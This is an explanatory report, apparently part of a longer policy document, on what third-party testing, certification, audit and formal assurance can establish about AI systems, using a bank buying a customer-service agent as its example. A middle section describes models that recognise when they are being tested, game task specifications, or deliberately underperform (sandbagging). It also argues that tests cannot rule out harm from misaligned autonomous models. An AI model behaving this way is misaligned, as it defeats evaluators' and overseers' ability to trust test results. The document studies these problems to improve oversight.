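# What Third-Party Testing and Formal Assurance Can Establish About AI Systems

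## What testing, certification, audit and assurance mean

Third-party testing and formal assurance are two ways for a body outside an AI company to examine the company's work and report its findings. A tester measures how a system behaves under set conditions and reports the result. A body that gives formal assurance goes further by concluding, in its own name, that the system or the organisation behind it meets stated criteria, and by indicating how confident it is. Both practices are older than AI. The vocabulary of testing and certification developed around manufactured goods, while the word "assurance" came from accountancy, according to the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024). People who work on AI have borrowed terms from both fields, and those terms are not always consistent with each other.

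Suppose a bank wants to buy a customer-service agent, a program that uses a language model and can answer customers' questions and act for them, such as by blocking a lost card. The vendor gives the bank four documents: a test report, a management-system certificate, an auditor's opinion and a safety case.

An outside laboratory wrote the test report. Its staff ran 2,000 scripted conversations in which a caller tried to obtain another customer's details, and the agent disclosed some information in six of them. The laboratory is responsible for the procedure and the count. Nobody asked it to judge whether six disclosures in 2,000 conversations is tolerable for a bank. It also tested the vendor's demonstration version, which was not connected to a real account system.

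In the certificate, a certification body attests that the vendor's management system meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The management system is the set of policies, roles and procedures by which the company runs its AI work. The certification body is responsible for its judgement of that system, but it has reached no conclusion about the agent, although a busy purchasing manager could easily think it had.

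In the signed auditor's opinion, an accounting firm concludes that the vendor complied with a written list of controls on payments and customer data between January and June. The firm is responsible for that conclusion, while the vendor's managers are responsible for the controls. The opinion does not establish that the list was adequate, or that the vendor is still complying with it in December, when the bank is buying.

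The vendor's engineers wrote the safety case, a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that the agent is safe enough for use in retail banking. It comes closest to answering the bank's question. But the vendor is vouching for its own product, and the bank cannot tell from the safety case whether any outsider has tried to find flaws in the argument.

All four documents could be accurate and the agent could still leak account details on its first day at the bank.

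### The vocabulary of conformity assessment

*Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, gives the reference definitions and is known in the trade as ISO/IEC 17000. Its broadest term, conformity assessment, means the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A requirement can be any stated need or expectation, detailed or general, and the object assessed can be a product, process, claim, person or organisation. The definition sets no minimum standard for the requirements themselves, so a vendor that meets easy requirements conforms as fully as one that meets hard ones.

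Five narrower terms matter for the bank.

| Term | Meaning in ISO/IEC 17000 | In the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure | The laboratory counts how often the agent discloses account details |
| Inspection | Examining an object and determining whether it meets detailed requirements or, by professional judgement, general ones | An expert reads transcripts and judges whether the agent handles complaints fairly |
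| Audit | Obtaining relevant information about an object and evaluating it objectively, to determine how far it meets the requirements | An assessor compares the vendor's records and practice with ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Certification | A third party's attestation about any object other than a conformity assessment body's competence | The certification body issues the certificate |
| Accreditation | A third party's attestation that a conformity assessment body is competent, impartial and consistent in specific work | An accreditation body vouches for the certification body |

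Testing, inspection and audit are ways of finding things out, and certification and accreditation are statements that somebody issues afterwards. Between these steps, ISO/IEC place a review of the evidence and a decision on whether it demonstrates that the object meets the requirements. Attestation means issuing a statement based on that decision. The laboratory in the example only reported its results. The definition of testing also lets a laboratory give its opinion on whether the results satisfy a requirement, so the bank could name a maximum leak rate and ask the laboratory whether the results meet it.

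An attestation, as ISO/IEC define it, always states that requirements have been met. An assessment can end in failure, but assessors do not issue certificates of non-conformity, so a buyer who finds that a vendor has no certificate cannot tell whether the vendor failed, withdrew or never applied. ISO/IEC also note that the assurance in an attestation is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee. If the agent sends a customer's money to the wrong account, the bank will have to rely on its contract with the vendor and on the general law.

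A certificate also has a scope, which is the range of objects or characteristics that the attestation covers. The bank should check that the scope includes the division that built the agent. The certifier repeats its checks at intervals to keep the certificate valid. ISO/IEC call this surveillance. The certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the vendor stops meeting the requirements. It can also suspend a certificate because the vendor asked, or because the certifier has temporarily stopped doing that kind of work, so a suspension alone is weak evidence of a fault.

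Accreditation is further removed from the agent than people often assume. The accreditation body examines the certifier, and the certifier examines the management system of the vendor that builds the agent. An accreditation body's authority may come from government, but ISO/IEC also allow it to come from contracts or market acceptance. The bank therefore learns little from the word "accredited" until it knows who accredited the certifier and for what work.

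The same vocabulary classifies assessments by who performs them. A first party provides the object being assessed or is itself that object. A second party has a user's interest in the object. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. The safety case is first-party work. If the bank's own security team attacks the agent before the bank signs, that is second-party work. The laboratory's test is third-party work only if the laboratory is independent of the vendor. ISO/IEC still class an internal audit as first-party when an outside consultant carries it out on the vendor's behalf and under its control. Their examples of second parties include consumer groups and regulators that enforce product law, because these represent users, though many readers would expect them to be third parties.

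### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants use terms that focus on the conclusion and the confidence behind it. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which writes the profession's international rules, covers work on subjects other than past financial statements. It defines an assurance engagement as one in which a practitioner gathers sufficient and appropriate evidence to express a conclusion meant to raise the confidence of an intended user, someone other than the party responsible for the subject. In the example, the vendor is the responsible party, the accounting firm is the practitioner and the bank is the intended user.

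The firm can provide either reasonable or limited assurance. The two differ in engagement risk, which is the risk that the practitioner gives an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially misstated. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces that risk to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, the practitioner accepts a greater risk and does less work, but still enough to raise users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential". Neither definition includes a percentage, so the practitioner judges what is acceptable in the circumstances, and two competent firms could judge differently.

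A reader can tell the two levels of assurance apart by how the conclusion is worded. With reasonable assurance, the firm states that in its opinion the vendor has complied with the criteria in all material respects, meaning apart from faults too small to sway a user's decision. With limited assurance, it states that, based on the work it did, "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the vendor has not complied. A firm could truthfully sign this second statement after opening ten payment records or ten thousand, so its value depends on how hard the firm looked.

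For that reason, the IAASB requires a limited-assurance report to state that the assurance is substantially lower than a reasonable-assurance engagement would have given. It also expects the report to summarize the work in more detail than a reasonable-assurance report would. This can mislead a casual reader, because the longer account of procedures usually comes with the weaker conclusion. The bank should read that summary first.

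AI evaluators also often state their conclusions in the negative form. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of companies that train the most capable models. The lowest is called "limited assurance", and the sample conclusion for that level is that a three-week evaluation produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues concede that work of this depth would not qualify as an audit under some other industries' standards.

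A practitioner who finds one serious fault in an otherwise sound subject gives a qualified conclusion, which holds "except for" that matter. If the faults are both material and pervasive, the conclusion is adverse. A practitioner who cannot get enough evidence must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one (a disclaimer) or withdraw. So if the vendor had refused to open its payment logs, the accounting firm could not have ignored the gap and given an unqualified conclusion. However, a vendor is unlikely to show an adverse conclusion to a customer, so the reports that buyers get from vendors will tend to be favourable.

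The firm must also consider events up to the date of its report and respond if it later learns of facts that would have changed its conclusion, but it has no duty to keep checking after that date. The IAASB suggests that reports on internal controls include a warning that past effectiveness is not relevant to future periods, because conditions change and compliance can slacken. This arrangement works less well for an AI agent than for a payroll system, because the vendor can replace the agent's underlying model overnight. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want auditors to state the conditions under which it lapses.

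Consulting and agreed-upon procedures can look like assurance but fall outside the definition. In agreed-upon procedures, a client specifies the checks and the practitioner reports the findings without drawing a conclusion. The bank's test report is closer to this than to an auditor's opinion. Practitioners who are not accountants may use the standard if they meet ethical and quality-control rules at least as demanding as the accounting profession's. The IAASB warns against vague wording, such as claiming to have done the work "by reference to" ISAE 3000. It also bars practitioners from reporting through a symbol alone, so a badge on the vendor's website should lead to a written report.

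### Where usage diverges

Standards bodies and accountants define "attestation" differently. ISO/IEC uses it to mean issuing a statement that an object meets requirements. For IAASB, in an attestation engagement, someone other than the practitioner, often the company itself, first measures the subject against the criteria, and the practitioner then gives a conclusion on the result. If the practitioner does the measuring, the engagement is "direct". People writing about AI have inherited both senses, and they disagree more widely over "audit" and "assurance".

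*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) draws the sharpest distinction between audit and assurance. It defines an audit as an examination of an AI system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, to determine what is wrong with the system and where it breaks the rules. Assurance covers both the outcomes and the processes that produced them, throughout the system's life. It is meant to be constructive, so the assessor works with the people involved to reduce risks. Under these definitions, audit is a major part of assurance.

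In their method, the assessor interviews everyone from managers to end-users, collects data, code and documents, and scores process and outcome separately for each stage of development. The system as a whole then receives one of four grades. The lowest means the assessor did not get enough access to evaluate it, much like an accountant's disclaimer. The team tried the method on a document-tagging tool at a large private firm, where it interviewed four employees, and on a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, where it interviewed seven people. The housing tool was still in testing, which suits a method meant to catch problems early. The firm had already decommissioned the tagging tool, so that assessment was retrospective, like an audit. Six outside experts also commented on the framework. Kim and colleagues present this as early evidence that the method is usable, but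 they have not yet shown that it improves systems.

The bank's papers illustrate the useful contrast between outcome and process, since the laboratory examined what the agent did and the certifier examined how the vendor works. The appeal to accounting is weaker. Kim and colleagues take from accounting the idea that an audit checks records while assurance examines how people produce them. But the full title of ISAE 3000 refers to assurance engagements "other than audits or reviews of historical financial information", so a financial audit is one kind of assurance engagement, distinguished by its subject. The accountants' definition also does not include helpfulness. A practitioner may add recommendations to a report but must keep them separate from the conclusion, and much of the continuing work with developers that Kim and colleagues describe would count as consulting. They acknowledge that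 other researchers use "audit" for evaluations that cover the whole lifecycle. They chose "assurance" partly because "audit" suggests punishment and compliance.

The UK government uses "assurance" more broadly still, to mean the process of measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. The techniques it lists range from risk assessments and bias audits to conformity assessment and mathematical proof. Assurance in this sense need not be independent, since the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists developers and deployers, as well as outside firms, among those who can carry it out. The department counts more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, but says that third-party assurance firms are a relatively small portion of it.

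Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" as their broadest term. For them, an audit is a systematic assessment by a qualified party, and it provides assurance, the degree of confidence that a reader can reasonably place in its conclusions. Kim and colleagues instead treat audit as a component of assurance. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from September 2026, also uses "assessment" for any arrangement in which third parties assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI systems.

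If the vendor's sales team tells the bank that the agent "has been through AI assurance", the phrase could mean an internal risk assessment (in the British sense), a round of staff interviews and a maturity grade (in Kim and colleagues' sense) or a signed conclusion from an independent practitioner (in the accountants' sense). To learn anything from the claim, the bank has to ask who reached what conclusion, against which criteria and on how much evidence.

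### Terms from here on

From here on, a third party is a body independent of both a system's supplier and its user, as in ISO/IEC 17000. Kim and colleagues use the term more loosely, for anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which could include an employee from another department. A test, or evaluation, measures how a system behaves under set conditions and reports the result. An audit systematically examines evidence against set criteria and produces findings. "Verifier" means any outside body that tests, audits or certifies, and is used where the difference between these activities does not matter.

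Formal assurance is an accountable conclusion by a qualified body, at a stated level of confidence, that a system or organisation meets stated criteria. British policy uses "assurance" more broadly. Certification is one form of formal assurance, although a certifier does not normally choose between "limited" and "reasonable" assurance, and the rules of the certification scheme determine how thorough the examination is. The bank therefore has formal assurance from both the certificate and the auditor's opinion, but both concern how the vendor runs its business. Its only independent evidence about the agent's behaviour is the test report, which does not conclude that the agent is good enough. The safety case would be formally assured only if a qualified outsider examined it and signed a conclusion.

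Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of a system satisfies a precise specification. Formal assurance rests on a qualified body's judgement of evidence, which may include such a proof.

This report often refers to two government testers, AISI and CAISSI. AISI is the UK AI Security Institute, known until February 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models and declines to certify them. CAISSI is its American counterpart at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and took its present name in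 autumn 2026, following the wording of an executive order that renamed AI "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects on another agency.

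## What a test result can and cannot show about risk

The laboratory in the bank's case reported six disclosures in 2,000 attempts, which shows that the agent can leak account details. The estimated disclosure rate for callers like the scripted ones is 0.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 0.65%.

Now suppose the laboratory had seen no disclosures. The bank would learn less from this than the vendor would probably claim in its brochure, because a single occurrence proves that a system can do something, but no number of attempts without one proves that it cannot. The same holds when testers look for dangerous skills. In December 2026, AISI found that two OpenAI models could take over its hardest simulated company network, which proved they had this ability. If they had failed, the result would have been evidence only about those attempts.

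### The rule of three

A clean run of tests does still limit how often a system is likely to fail. Call the true failure rate p, and suppose that the trials are independent of one another and resemble real use. The chance that n trials in a row all go well is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so:

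p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean trials the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. A popular assistant might handle 10 million requests a day, and a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures a day.

The 0.1% figure is an upper bound, not an estimate. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tester has no grounds for saying so. To bring the bound down to one failure a day at that volume, the tester would need 30 million trials without a failure, as many as the assistant handles in three days of real use. Raising the confidence level to 99% would require still more trials, because the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.6.

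Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a failure-free run implies about future use. An observer who had no prior opinion of the software and has seen it run without failure for a time t₀ should put the chance of a further failure-free period t at t₀/(t₀ + t). By this formula, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Counting requests instead of hours, an assistant that has completed 3,000 trials without a failure has about a 0.03% chance of handling its next 10 million requests without one.

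An observer who already believes the software is reliable will reach a more optimistic estimate after testing, but most of the optimism comes from that belief. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who tests for only a thousand hours and wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours must more or less believe that figure before testing.

### Failure rates too low to test

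Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Civil aircraft makers must meet a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over a 30-year life, and each aircraft carries several critical systems.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test the reliability of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A tester running a single copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait would still be 114 years, and one failure is too few for a sound estimate.

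Fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement can still take far too long. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent errors first, so the ones that remain take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once every 5,000 years of running.

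Some systems need less testing time, because the total number of inputs matters more than the number of hours. Butler and Finelli found that a system that takes one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing to meet the same target if a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He warned that standards are unlikely to require a measurement that is often impractical, so a company that only follows the standard may skip it even where it is possible.

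AI testers have an advantage over aircraft engineers because they can run thousands of copies of a model cheaply and at the same time. If a computer can mark the answers, testers can establish a bound of one in a million on the failure rate, provided they can pay for enough runs. But Butler and Finelli also noted that deciding whether each output is correct often takes longer than producing it. For example, someone may have to read the transcript of a conversation with an upset customer to judge whether the model handled it correctly.

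### Waymo's miles and the freeway ban

Driverless cars are the best-documented case of makers trying to show that an AI system is safe by using it. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND research institute, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, according to the rule of three. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

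Even that calculation assumes a perfect record. If the fleet's true death rate matched the human one, estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars, because that precision requires about 96 observed deaths. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet of 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Safer cars would need even more miles, because deaths would be rarer. Injuries and ordinary crashes are far more common than deaths, so evidence about them accumulates much sooner.

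Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. That total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million only by coincidence, since their figure is for miles without a death and Waymo's main results combine deaths with serious injuries. In those results, its cars were in 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas, or roughly three crashes against an expected 58. They were in 82% fewer crashes causing any injury, or about 180 against 1,020.

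The company made these calculations itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the federal regulator, and it publishes the data. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an outside study that also found fewer crashes, with 1.28 per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. Only a very large error could turn differences of this size into a disadvantage.

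On November 5, 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, the Associated Press reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state on November 11. The Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" to the public, although the cars had hit nothing in the construction closure and nobody was hurt there.

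The safety record and the ban are compatible. Waymo compares its cars with a human benchmark that covers surface streets but not freeways. A crash count also omits a car that enters a work zone and happens to miss the crew. Even if such events were counted, a few of them would barely change an average over 271 million miles, though they matter a great deal to people repairing a road at night.

*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that similar incidents had already occurred on May 18, and that the department said the incursions had recurred despite corrective actions and restrictions. Waymo also paused freeway driving in its other markets. California will lift its ban when the company demonstrates that it has corrected the fault, and more miles on city streets would not demonstrate this.

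### The assumptions behind the bound

The derivation of the rule of three assumed that the tests resembled real use, that nobody was trying to make the system fail, that the tester elicited the system's full capabilities, and that the system stayed the same afterwards. All four assumptions can fail at once for an AI system.

Representative inputs are hard to obtain. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure applies only to a product in a particular environment, and that engineers had no method for translating a figure from one environment to another. The bank's laboratory used scripted callers and a demonstration version without a real account system, so its figure may be a fair guide only to how the product performs under those conditions.

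The trials also have to be independent, and test designers can break this requirement without noticing. Suppose a laboratory writes 100 scripts and runs each 30 times, and the agent responds to each script in much the same way every time. The report will list 3,000 trials, but these provide little more information than 100 would, so the upper bound on the failure rate should be nearer 3% than 0.1%.

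Even a representative sample can miss a rare group of users. If one caller in 10,000 is acting for an elderly parent under a power of attorney, and the agent mishandles every such call, a run of 3,000 representative trials would miss the problem about 74% of the time. The bound would still be correct, because the overall failure rate is only 0.01%. But all the failures would fall on this one group, much as the construction closures concentrated Waymo's failures on road crews.

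Fraudsters also make the calculation unreliable, because they do not choose their inputs at random. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of working, an attacker who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker can then reuse the wording that worked and share it with others, so the average rate no longer predicts how often attacks will succeed.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests of deliberate misuse require evaluators who are better than the attackers at drawing out dangerous behaviour. Evaluators can gain an edge by working with versions of a model that lack safety training, or by training a copy specifically for the dangerous task. They lose this edge if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or if somebody steals them.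 Barnett and Thiergart thought evaluators could probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a hostile state, whose abilities are secret.

Test results can depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's abilities. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. In one set of cybersecurity tests, it exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a type of software flaw. Researchers on Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning the tools and instructions that surround a model while it works. It exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. The error in the original result came from the set-up, so a statistical interval around the 5%, which accounts only for the limited size of the sample, would not have included the later results.

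The model is old, and Barnett and Thiergart thought later ones might depend less on scaffolding, which would narrow the gap. They called this prediction very uncertain. A more serious problem is that nobody has a principled way to tell when elicitation is complete. A tester who stops finding improvements may have reached the model's limit or run out of ideas.

Finally, the bound applies only to the version that the laboratory tested. A replacement model starts with no clean trials of its own, and repairing a model raises the same difficulty. Most predictions of reliability from a record of repairs rest on the assumption that every fix works, or that any setbacks average out over time. Littlewood and Strigini object that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make the system. To regain confidence, the tester has to run the repaired system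 for a long time.

A developer's good record helps less than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if all n of its earlier products met the requirement, the chance that the next one will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2), again for an observer with no prior opinion. Eight sound releases in a row would therefore support 90% confidence in the ninth. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this was probably optimistic, because it treats each new product as similar to the last.

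### Models that recognise tests, and models that cheat

A language model might answer differently in a test than in ordinary use, because signs that it is being tested can affect its answers. Researchers call a model's ability to tell the two apart "evaluation awareness". Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) write in *EvalDetectBench*, a project with co-authors at AISI, that the most capable models can often do this. Their benchmark measures how reliably a model recognises evaluations and how easy a given evaluation is to recognise. The second measurement is more useful to a laboratory, which can check its own test for giveaways before relying on the result.

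*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which a third-party evaluator declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, that is, whether it pursued aims its developers did not intend. The model had said so often that it might be in a test that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. The evaluator was right to decline, much as an accountant would issue a disclaimer if the evidence were unreliable.

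A model that never mentions being tested may still have noticed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an extremely low rate of such remarks, but the researchers treat their count as a lower bound because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (August 2026) therefore examined how six models with public weights represented evaluation internally, as well as whether they put this into words, whether the awareness affected what they wrote, and how these things developed during training. An outside tester who can only send messages to a model cannot measure its internal representations.

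The May study is mainly about specification gaming, a form of cheating in which a model scores well on a task by a route its designer did not intend. The researchers compared how often reasoning models did this across tasks and levels of reasoning effort, and before and after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts. Cheating complicates the rule that one success proves an ability. An agent that passes a programming test through a loophole has shown that it can find the loophole, but perhaps nothing about its programming ability, so somebody has to check how it passed.

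Cheating on a test makes a model look more capable than it is. A model that recognises that it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or it may deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. Running more trials corrects none of these errors. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, three million trials without a failure will contain the same error as 3,000, even though they give a much tighter statistical bound on the failure rate.

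### How much weight evaluations can bear

Barnett and Thiergart build these difficulties into a general account in a paper they wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They accept that evaluations can prove that a capability is present and, with enough effort, can inform judgements about misuse of an existing model. They also value evaluations for scientific knowledge and as shared evidence for policy arguments. But they hold that no amount of testing will let evaluators set an upper limit on what a model can do, reliably forecast what the next one will do, or rule out harm from a system that acts on its own.

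Forecasting matters because developers want a warning before a model gains a dangerous ability. They usually plan to watch for precursors. For instance, a model might learn to find software flaws before it can exploit them, and the developer would use the interval to tighten security. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this plan could fail. The interval may be shorter than the gap between scheduled tests, or a single advance may produce the precursor and the dangerous ability at the same time, in which case more frequent testing would not help.

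The case against relying on tests is strongest for autonomous systems. When testing for misuse, testers need to find only the abilities that human attackers could find, whereas a misaligned model might use abilities that no human has managed to draw out. Testers can set up situations in which a model could do harm apparently unobserved, but good behavior there does not show that the model would behave well elsewhere. Training a model to display its full abilities can counter sandbagging where humans have examples to train on, but they have none for kinds of attack that nobody has yet invented. Testing the finished product may also come too late, since a developer could lose control of a misaligned model during training or internal use.

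The claim about upper limits is true but easy to overstate. A decision to release a model usually depends on what people with a certain amount of skill and money could get it to do in the coming months, rather than on everything anyone could ever get it to do. A well-equipped tester can gather real evidence on that. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle for misuse, but object that testing in 2024 fell well short. Their objection concerns effort and access, which developers and governments can improve. Barnett and Thiergart recommend giving outside auditors the same access that developers have.

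They also limit their claims to testing based on a model's observed behaviour. The internal measurements in the August 2026 study go slightly beyond this kind of testing. Mathematical proof would go much further, but it raises its own problems, which belong with the discussion of safety cases. Barnett and Thiergart say testers lack a dependable way to tell how a model will use its abilities in a situation it has never encountered, and for now neither approach provides one.

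As a remedy, the companion paper *Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes that regulators make developers state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations. The bank could do the same on a smaller scale by requiring its laboratory to say where the scripts came from, how many hours its staff spent trying to break the agent, which version they tested and whether the agent showed signs of recognising the test. This would take little effort, and it would have exposed the problem of the demonstration version at once.

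Barnett and Thiergart go further and say that development should stop if a developer cannot justify the assumptions. They also believe that nobody can yet justify the assumptions about autonomous systems, so a regulator who applied the rule strictly would have to halt work on the most capable models. Readers who think those models pose a serious danger may accept that, while others can adopt the disclosure without the halt.

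### From a capability to a risk

Even if a test avoids all these faults and the measured rate is exactly right, that rate is not a measure of risk, because risk also depends on who uses the system, what they use it for, and what could prevent harm.

All 2,000 test conversations were attempts to obtain another customer's details, so the six disclosures give a leak rate of 0.3% per attack, not per call. If 50 impostors ring the bank each day, the agent will leak about once a week. If a gang automates the calls and makes 50,000 attempts a day, it will leak 150 times a day. The agent and the test result are the same in both cases, but the risk differs a thousandfold. The harm also depends on what the agent discloses, such as a home address or the answers to security questions, and on whether the bank makes another check before moving money.

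To judge risk from a test result, an assessor also needs a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, by what steps and with what resources. Engineers do something similar for accidents. Littlewood and Strigini write that the designers of an industrial plant would ideally decide how reliable its computer must be by analysing how the computer can fail, and then how each kind of failure would affect the rest of the plant. The second analysis requires knowledge of the plant that no test of the computer can supply.

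A threat model for dangerous skills has to include what attackers could do without the AI system. Barnett and Thiergart note that a sophisticated group may find it easier to carry out an attack directly than to get help from a model no more skilled than its own members. The model becomes more useful to them if it is more skilled than they are, or if it reduces the effort so much that they can attack a thousand targets instead of one. A model of modest ability could therefore add more risk than its score on a difficult test would suggest. A threat model can also omit a route to harm that nobody has thought of, and testers will miss the capabilities involved if they never look for them.

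The threat model also has to be weighed against the alternative. Littlewood and Strigini point out that human surgeons are known to make mistakes, so even a moderately dependable surgical robot could often reduce the danger to patients. Waymo likewise compares its cars with human drivers, although it says that its crash figures do not establish whether the cars are safe enough, and relies on its safety case for that. The bank can compare its agent with its call-centre staff, who almost certainly sometimes give account details to impostors. Until it finds out how often they do, it cannot say whether an agent that does so in 0.3% of attempts would make its customers' accounts safer or less safe.

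## What government testing institutes do and what they conclude

The bank's laboratory could measure how often the agent leaked, but it could not know who would attack the bank or how hard they would try. Government institutes can draw on what their countries' security agencies know about real attackers, and some developers let them examine models before release. They mostly use these advantages to find out what frontier models can do, and their published conclusions are often narrower than the headlines about them.

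### From access to report

Only the developer has a copy of a frontier model before its release, so government testing at that stage begins with an agreement. AISI has announced voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research memorandum with Google DeepMind and, in May 2026, a partnership with Microsoft that covers high-risk capabilities and safeguards. CAISI also works through voluntary agreements.

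AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes how the institute chose, prepared and ran its tests. It focused on models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones, using the computing power spent on training as a rough guide, and acknowledged that this rule could miss other dangerous systems.

What testers can learn depends heavily on which version of a model they receive. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests and add filters, so a tester who has only the public version learns how well those safeguards work and much less about the model's underlying abilities. AISI therefore asks for both the version the developer will release and a "helpful-only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse. It also wants to switch safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model (train it further on a particular kind of task). It also asks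 to talk to the staff who know the model best and to see the company's own test results.

To protect its test questions, AISI seeks guarantees that the developer will not log what AISI's testers type. A developer that recorded the questions could train its next model on them, perhaps without meaning to.

Testers often get the model shortly before its launch. To save time, AISI designs the tests, reviews them and drafts the report before it receives the model. The draft sets out the tasks, the scoring, the comparisons and the kinds of headline claims the results might support. AISI calls this preregistration. Preregistration also makes it harder to pick a flattering or alarming measure after seeing the scores.

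The tests themselves come in three tiers, which AISI described in 2024 as a pilot and an ideal to work towards.

| Tier | What the testers do | When AISI uses it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, light | Automated questions and tasks across many areas | To spot possible concerns quickly | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checking and reporting |
| 2, standard | Elicitation tailored to the model, new attack strategies, some expert probing | When tier 1 suggests a relevant advance on earlier models | 1–2 weeks |
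| 3, elevated | Extensive expert probing, sometimes trials with human volunteers | After a large jump in capability or worrying results in tier 2 | Several weeks |

This arrangement reserves labor-intensive testing for the models that seem to need it, but it relies on automated tier 1 tests to identify those models. AISI concedes that tier 1 has low accuracy and may not draw out a model's most advanced abilities. If an automated test misses a dangerous skill, testers may never look for it by hand. AISI listed as an open scientific question how far results from one tier can substitute for results from the next.

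A score is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Getting 60% on questions about handling dangerous viruses might be alarming if trained virologists get 40%, but unremarkable if a novice with a search engine gets 65%. AISI compares models with other models or with people, choosing experts or novices depending on the threat. For some risks it runs an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the AI system and others use existing tools such as internet search. Small design choices can change the result. For example, volunteers with no reason to try hard will do badly, which makes the model look more impressive.

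AISI aims to report to the developer before release, so that the company can still fix weak safeguards. The government also learns from the findings, and the public sees what AISI decides to publish. In 2024 AISI was still working out how to tell a developer about findings that affect national security, and how much of its method it could share without revealing the tests. An outside reader of an AISI report should therefore expect conclusions and a description of the work, but not enough detail to repeat the test. Under a voluntary agreement, AISI cannot delay a launch, and the developer decides what to do about the results.

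### The Zero Energy cyber range

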